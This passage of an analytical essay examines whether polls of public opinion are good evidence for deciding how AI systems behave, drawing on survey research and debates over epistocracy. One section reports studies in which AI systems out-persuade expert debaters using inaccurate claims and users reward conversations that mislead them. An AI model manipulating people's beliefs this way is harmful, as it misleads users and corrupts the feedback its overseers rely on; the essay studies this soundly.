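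Stanford also held a deliberative poll in October 2025 on the regulation of AI systems that make decisions about people, for example in hiring and housing. Colorado's AI law was the starting point. The poll had 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The Colorado groups are so small that chance alone can produce a gap of 18 percentage points between them in a single survey.

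### Public input without a second interview

Two developers have used public input more directly. In 2023, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each rule, so they didn't have to invent a preference. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. In 2025 OpenAI had about 1,000 people in various countries compare chatbot replies to sensitive questions, then checked their judgments against its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

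Both exercises collected people's judgments only once. A single round can show which rules many people like and where a company's document departs from public opinion, but not how many of the same people would choose the same rules or replies a month later. Judging by the kidney study, rules that nearly everyone liked would probably win again, while the results for rules that narrowly won or lost are less certain to hold.

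A newer proposal would let AI agents take part in discussions on people's behalf, which would make it cheaper to consult many more people. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 746 Americans. Each person considered an AI safety topic and divided a budget among four priorities, such as personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance. They did this before and after each of three processes: joining a discussion with four AI agents, having an agent interview them and then speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy.

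People's budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. The paper treats these changes as updates in response to the process. But the average ignores the direction of each change, so two people who move 15 points in opposite directions average 15, not zero. Someone who has to split 100% among four unfamiliar priorities will rarely give the same numbers twice, even if nothing has happened in between.

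Only the 1.5-point difference between the two processes, which is small but statistically significant, clearly comes from the processes themselves. To find out how much of the remaining 13.9 points is ordinary inconsistency, Anthis and colleagues would have needed a control group that filled in the budget, did something unrelated for as long as the discussion lasted, and then filled in the budget again.

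## Whether unstable opinion is a weak guide for setting AI behavior

The evidence on AI polls suggests an argument against using them to decide how AI systems should behave. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Raw opinion about AI is ill-informed and shifts with features of the question that shouldn't matter.
2. Answers that shift in this way are poor evidence of what people value.
3. The behavior of AI systems should rest on good evidence of what people value.
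4. So raw opinion should count for little in deciding how AI systems behave.

The conclusion that unstable opinion is a weak guide covers only the answers people give without briefing or time to reflect, so better ways of asking might still provide useful guidance. The conclusion also depends on what developers would use instead of polls. A developer who ignores a poll still has to decide how its AI should behave, and will often rely on its own employees' guesses about what people want. Weak poll evidence can be better than those guesses, which nobody tests with split-sample experiments.

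### How much raw opinion shifts

In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of mostly American and British research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also think that opinion research can help developers decide how to shape a model's behavior. These views are compatible because some questions are much more sensitive than others to how they are asked. YouGov's three wordings of a six-month pause gave similar results, while people's estimates of extinction risk were vastly lower when given as odds than as percentages. The premise that opinion is unstable therefore fits numerical estimates and choices between unfamiliar policies much better than it fits the general wish for caution.

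Some of the survey features that change people's answers are relevant to the question. Support for the pause was only 51% when Rethink Priorities told people that other technology leaders opposed it. People who know little about AI have a good reason to consider who opposes an idea, so the lower figure may reflect a sensible use of the only information they had. They have no similar reason to change their answer when a survey uses a slider.

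Shifting answers can also be good evidence for some purposes. In the 2023 Meta forum, support for some chatbot behaviors changed a lot, but Americans ranked the behaviors in almost the same order before and after the forum, so their initial answers were still a good guide to which ones they liked most.

In the kidney study, people wavered mostly over close calls. If someone wavers because two options seem about equally good, a developer who picks either one does them little harm by their own standards. But people also waver when they haven't understood the question, and then the wrong choice could matter a great deal to them.

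### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Defenders of polls often reply that individual mistakes cancel out in a large sample. *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public* (Page and Shapiro 1988) provides the best-known evidence. It covers 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked Americans at least twice since 1935. On 58% of them, the national result never changed by six points or more. Of the 173 asked often enough to reveal swings back and forth, only 18% showed any.

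Page and Shapiro accept that many individuals give unstable answers but deny that the totals are random. If people answered by coin toss, every question would split evenly, but real majorities are often lopsided and consistent across related questions. When totals did change, Page and Shapiro could nearly always point to an event, a social trend or something in the news that would give a reasonable person cause to reconsider.

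This is strong evidence against the idea that the public is fickle, but it comes from comparing answers to identical questions. If a loaded phrase adds ten points to support, it will add about ten points every time, so the results will look steady even though each one is wrong. For a developer, repeated raw polls are therefore a more reliable guide to whether opinion has changed than to how much support there is.

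A larger sample doesn't remove this kind of error. With 1,000 respondents who split evenly, the standard error from sampling is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. If the wording also pushes the result *b* points away from the true figure, the typical total error is

$$\text{total error} = \sqrt{SE^2 + b^2}$$

If a poll of 1,000 people has a sampling error of 1.6 points and a wording effect of 10 points, its total error is √(1.6² + 10²), or about 10.1 points. A developer who paid for 100,000 interviews instead would cut the sampling error to 0.16 points, but the total error would still be about 10.0 points.

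The formula assumes that there is a true figure. When two wordings give results ten points apart, at least one must be off by five points or more, and nobody knows which is closer. If Zaller and Feldman are right, there may be no single true figure, only the various answers people would give with different considerations in mind, and surveying more people wouldn't help with that either.

People can also share a mistake about the facts. Such mistakes are central to the economist Bryan Caplan's case against majority rule in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound. He cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, though it is a small one. Hardly anyone makes the opposite mistake, so the errors don't cancel out. In *Majorities Against Utility* (2008), Caplan concludes that voters'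 errors usually compound.

The public shares some mistaken beliefs about AI, such as that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. But each mistake distorts only the preferences that depend on it, so Caplan's point is a much stronger reason to doubt particular poll results than to dismiss them all.

### Choosing well without knowing much

People can sometimes use a *cue*, such as the position of someone whose interests they understand, to make the choice they would make with full information. The political scientist Arthur Lupia studied this in Los Angeles after a 1988 election with five competing ballot measures on insurance. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew which ones the insurance industry favored voted much like voters who knew a lot.

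Even the philosopher Jason Brennan, a strong critic of universal voting, accepts that relying on someone else's judgment can work. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he imagines a voter named Sally who knows nothing about the candidates except which ones her clever and reasonable sister supports. He writes that Sally may be a competent voter, although she would fail a test of political knowledge.

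Good cues about AI are harder to find. Neither American party had a unified position on federal regulation in 2026, and many voters were unsure where President Trump stood. The industry's motives are also harder to judge than in Lupia's case, where Californians could assume that insurers were protecting their profits. When the heads of AI companies call for slower development, a voter can't easily tell whether they fear the technology, want to hold back smaller competitors, or both.

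Cues work better on narrower questions. A parent who knows nothing about language models can still follow a pediatricians' association on whether chatbots should act as companions for children. But most survey respondents have only seconds to answer and aren't told what any group they trust recommends. A pollster could add that information, though critics might then call the question leading. Page and Shapiro also found that the public tends to follow the experts and commentators who appear on television, and that some of what it hears from public figures is misleading, which is a reason to be careful about relying on cues.

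### From weak opinion to rule by those who know more

Even if raw opinion deserves little weight, a developer could still hold a deliberative forum, let users choose their own settings, or obey the law and otherwise leave the matter open. To conclude that people who know more should decide, one needs further premises. According to Brennan, the philosopher David Estlund identified three: that at least some political questions have correct answers, that some people know more of those answers than others, and that knowing more justifies authority over those who know less.

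In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund accepts the claims about truth and knowledge but rejects the claim about authority. He gives the example of a doctor, whose opinion we have good reason to accept but whose right to operate on us comes mainly from our consent. He calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy".

Brennan replies that his argument doesn't need that step, because he claims only that incompetent people should not have power over others. He compares voters to a jury that convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence. Enforcing the verdict would be wrong even if the defendant were guilty. He generalizes this into a *competence principle*: it is unjust to use force to take people's life, liberty or property, or to change their prospects significantly, when the decision to do so is incompetent or morally unreasonable. He thinks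 universal suffrage violates this principle, and that restricting the vote, for instance to people who pass an exam, would be less unjust.

His principle applies to each decision separately, so even a jury with a perfect record must not convict the next defendant carelessly. It therefore fits opinion polls better than most complaints about public ignorance do, because a thoughtful, well-read person who spends eight seconds on a question about chatbots and grief has also judged carelessly. But the obvious remedy is to give her more time, and there is no reason to exclude her.

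The principle covers only decisions imposed by force. A user who finds a chatbot too flirtatious can usually switch to another, but a person whose benefits claim goes through a government AI system cannot. The principle also applies to whoever holds the power. Employees of AI companies now decide most of what chatbots do, and nobody selected them by testing whether they understand what users value. Anyone who argues that companies should keep making these decisions because the public is unreliable would have to show that the companies' judgment is good enough.

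Caplan compared the public with experts to show who knows better. In the survey he used, 47% of the public thought that "too many immigrants" was a major reason why the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists thought it was not a reason at all. The gap between the two groups' economic beliefs shrank only slightly when he adjusted for income, job security, gender and race, so he concluded that the economists' privileges did not explain it. He suggested giving college graduates an extra vote, or letting a council of economists strike down laws.

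This method suits factual questions about AI, such as whether a warning makes people less likely to take a dangerous dose, but not the question of how much annoyance users should put up with for that safety. No profession has the expertise to answer that for everyone else. Caplan's adjustment for self-interest would also be harder to make, because many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies whose products are under discussion. Adjusting for their interests could mean excluding most of the experts.

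Landa and Pevnick (2019) describe two standard objections to epistocracy. The first is that reasonable people disagree about who knows better, and the second is that those who do know better may have biases that cancel out their advantage. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend the second objection by arguing that choosing voters for their observed competence will often itself bias the electorate.

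The seven-country experiment on AI regulation shows how this could happen. The preference for safety over innovation was weaker among highly educated, well-paid professionals, but not among people who did well on a short quiz about AI. Giving this privileged group extra votes would therefore push policy toward innovation, with no sign that the group's weaker preference for safety came from knowing more about AI.

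Experts' answers also depend on how researchers ask. In a 1982 experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues, doctors were more likely to choose surgery for lung cancer when they saw survival rates than when they saw the equivalent death rates. AI researchers gave a higher probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100 in one answer format than in another. *Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority is justified only if it corrects other people's unreliability without reintroducing very similar problems. AI researchers' long-range forecasts about AI don't clearly pass that test, though the public's answers varied even more.

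An epistocrat can fairly reply that experts only have to do better than the public, and they probably do on many technical questions. But *Against Epistocracy* points to a strong link between political knowledge and dogmatism, so well-informed people may give steadier answers partly because they are less willing to reconsider. Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason* that a group's intelligence depends on how differently its members think as well as on how able they are, so a group of engineers might all overlook a problem that a night nurse would notice.

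### Equal say

Many people would object to epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, even if experts made fewer mistakes than the public. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that everyone's interests matter equally, and that people disagree about what those interests require. He also argues that those who decide for others tend to misjudge their interests, often in ways that suit themselves. In his view, an equal say in common decisions lets everyone see that they count as much as anyone else.

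Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough to justify democracy, because tossing a coin is also fair. He thinks power over people needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), his reply to Caplan, he writes that some citizens could reasonably doubt that graduates or economists should have more say. His argument doesn't require those doubts to be correct.

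Neither philosopher bases the case for democracy on the reliability of individual opinions, so showing that answers change with a question's wording does not refute either of them. Their arguments cast doubt on the third premise, because if people have a claim to a say in how powerful AI systems treat them, a developer should ask them even when their answers are poor evidence.

But giving people an equal say requires stable opinions to count. If rewording a question moves the result of a 1,000-person survey by ten points, whoever writes the question has as much influence as 100 respondents. And if someone answers at random, counting their answer gives them no influence over anything they care about.

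Elections reduce this problem but don't remove it. Voters know in advance what they will be asked and that their answer counts. They have weeks to hear from both sides, and can stay home if they have no view. Few of these conditions hold in a poll, so the argument for giving everyone an equal say is a much stronger argument for a vote or a citizens' forum than for a survey.

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, also doubt that surveys give people much of a say. They reviewed 44 papers reporting public surveys on AI. Attitude surveys belong on the fourth of eight rungs, "consultation", on a 1969 ladder of citizen participation. Respondents can't correct the researchers' interpretation and usually never see the results.

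Their review also suggests that few researchers check whether answers are stable. Of the 44 papers, 38 reported no testing of their materials before the survey, and only one reported several rounds. Some researchers may have run tests without reporting them, and the review can't show how far any of the results were wrong.

Tahaei and colleagues tried out a survey on 300 people in six countries. While preparing it, they learned that people in Japan could take a question asking for a "story" about AI to mean either a factual event or a rumor. A faithful translation would not have revealed the problem. Despite their paper's title, they don't want researchers to give up surveys. They suggest questions for survey designers to ask themselves, including whether the people affected could help choose the topics, which would give the question writers less influence.

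### Opinions that come from the chatbot

Even a well-worded poll could mislead a developer if people got their opinions from the developer's own product. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI systems moved people about 14 points toward the position the systems argued for. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people about 8 points.

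The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims. They averaged about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. So a change of mind after such a conversation is weak evidence that the person has learned something true.

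If a developer trains a chatbot to match a mistaken poll, the chatbot could move public opinion toward the mistake. Suppose half the public wants chatbots to act like humans, but a loaded question puts the figure at 60%. The developer trains its chatbot to reflect the 60%, and conversations with it move opinion a tenth of the way there, to 51%. If the next poll asks a fair question, the developer will see 51% and correct most of the mistake. If the poll repeats the loaded question, the developer will see 61% and train the chatbot to match. Support will then rise by about a point each round, even though nobody has heard a better reason for chatbots to act like humans.

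The effect may be small in everyday use. The AI systems in the experiment had instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots don't have. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later among people who answered again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) studied discussions of 65 policy proposals with six leading models that weren't told to persuade. People's views changed only modestly, and the changes tended to resemble those in deliberative polls. If that holds for questions about AI itself, talking to a chatbot about them may be partly like reading a balanced briefing. But it might not hold for questions that affect the interests of the chatbot's developer.

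Small effects could also add up, because people use chatbots repeatedly. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes evidence that people resist a chatbot's arguments less because they see it as less biased than a human. It also cites a finding that users gave higher ratings to conversations that risked leading them toward false beliefs or actions at odds with their values. A developer that trains its models on user ratings could therefore be rewarding influence that it should worry about.

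Changes in what people say may not carry over to what they do. In two experiments with 14,779 people, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI systems could get people to sign petitions and donate money. But it found no evidence that the systems' effects on attitudes and behavior were correlated. Someone persuaded in a conversation to favor humanlike chatbots may still choose a plain one.

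AI can also affect a survey more directly, when respondents use it to write their answers. In 2023, Tahaei and colleagues discarded 12 of their 300 responses because they appeared to come from an AI system or the internet. A fluent answer from a newer model would be harder to spot.

The public has always taken opinions from sources with interests of their own, as Page and Shapiro's work on television news shows. But in a poll about chatbots, people are judging the source itself, and the company reading the poll controls what that source tells them. Experts use the same chatbots, so handing them the decision wouldn't avoid the problem. A developer could measure the effect by paying a random half of a panel to stop using chatbots for a month before the survey. If the two halves gave the same answers, a month's use would have had little effect, though earlier conversations could still be influencing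 both.

### Better ways of asking

The available remedies deal with different faults, so a developer has to know what is wrong with a result before choosing one.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings | Quirks of a single question | Faults that all the wordings share |
| An index of many questions | Random and careless answers | Decisions that depend on one specific question |
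| A "don't know" option | Invented opinions | What unsure people would want if they thought about it |
| Briefing | Missing facts | Any slant in the briefing |
| Deliberation | Hasty answers | Uneven turnout, group pressure and high cost |
| Using raw opinion only for broad limits | Moderate errors of most kinds | Close or detailed questions |

Using several wordings costs little and would reduce the error a good deal. Suppose a typical wording is off by 10 points, and the wordings' errors are independent. If the developer divides 1,000 people among four wordings and averages the results, the wording error falls to 10/√4, or 5 points. Sampling error brings the total to about 5.2 points, about half the error of asking 100,000 people one question.

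The gain is smaller if the wordings share a fault, for example if none of them mentions what people would have to give up. When the errors of any two wordings have a correlation of *ρ*, the error of the average of *k* wordings is

$$\sqrt{b^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right) + SE^2}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four wordings leave an error of about 8.1 points, and even an unlimited number would leave an error of more than 7 points. The developer would do better to have critics of the proposal write some of the questions than to write more questions itself.

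An index deals with random error, which is the problem Achen emphasized, but it can't settle a question about one specific behavior.

A "don't know" option is the simplest protection against non-attitudes, but a developer should be careful about dropping the people who choose it. If people with less schooling choose it more often, leaving them out gives more weight to the educated, much as Caplan's extra vote would, but without anyone having argued for doing so. Reporting the unsure as a separate group avoids this.

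Briefing and deliberation change people's opinions as well as how researchers measure them. A forum of 250 people has a sampling error of about 3.2 points. If deliberation removed even half of a 10-point error from question wording, the total error would be about 5.9 points, still much lower than in the raw poll of 100,000. Deliberation may not remove that much, because the wording of the final questions can also affect participants' answers. The organizers could test this by giving random halves of the forum different wordings before and after the discussions. If people come away with firmer views, the gap between the wordings should shrink.

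Someone also has to write the briefing and choose the experts. An AI company that pays for the forum has an interest in the result, so an outside group with opposing interests should have a say in the materials.

Brennan's more basic objection, in *Against Democracy*, is that political participation and deliberation tend to make people more irrational, biased and mean. The Meta forum provides some evidence on both sides. The gap between popular and unpopular proposals widened, but the gaps between chatbot users and non-users mostly narrowed, which is not what Brennan's claim suggests. A moderated weekend with balanced materials may work better than ordinary political argument.

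Raw opinion is most useful when the result is so lopsided that a moderate error wouldn't change the decision. Before deliberating, 23% of the Americans in the Meta forum favored humanlike chatbots if users might not know they were talking to an AI, and 47% favored them if users did know. Suppose again that a typical wording is off by 10 points, with errors that follow a bell curve, and that the developer started with no idea of the true figures. There would then be less than a 1% chance that a majority really favored the chatbots that might deceive users, but nearly a 40% chance that a majority favored the ones that wouldn't. The developer could reasonably rule out the first kind based on a raw poll, but would need better evidence to decide about the second.

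A wide margin in a poll can be misleading if the poll left out an answer option, as the Moral Machine did, or used a statement so vague that hardly anyone would reject it. Raw polls are best for ruling things out, after a pilot in which people can object to the answer options.

A developer could combine the remedies by first running a cheap poll with several wordings and a "don't know" option. If the same answer wins by a wide margin under every wording, the developer could set a limit. It could send questions with close results, or on which many people are unsure, to a deliberative forum. If informed people still disagree and the choice affects only the user, such as how chatty an assistant should be, the developer can make it a setting.
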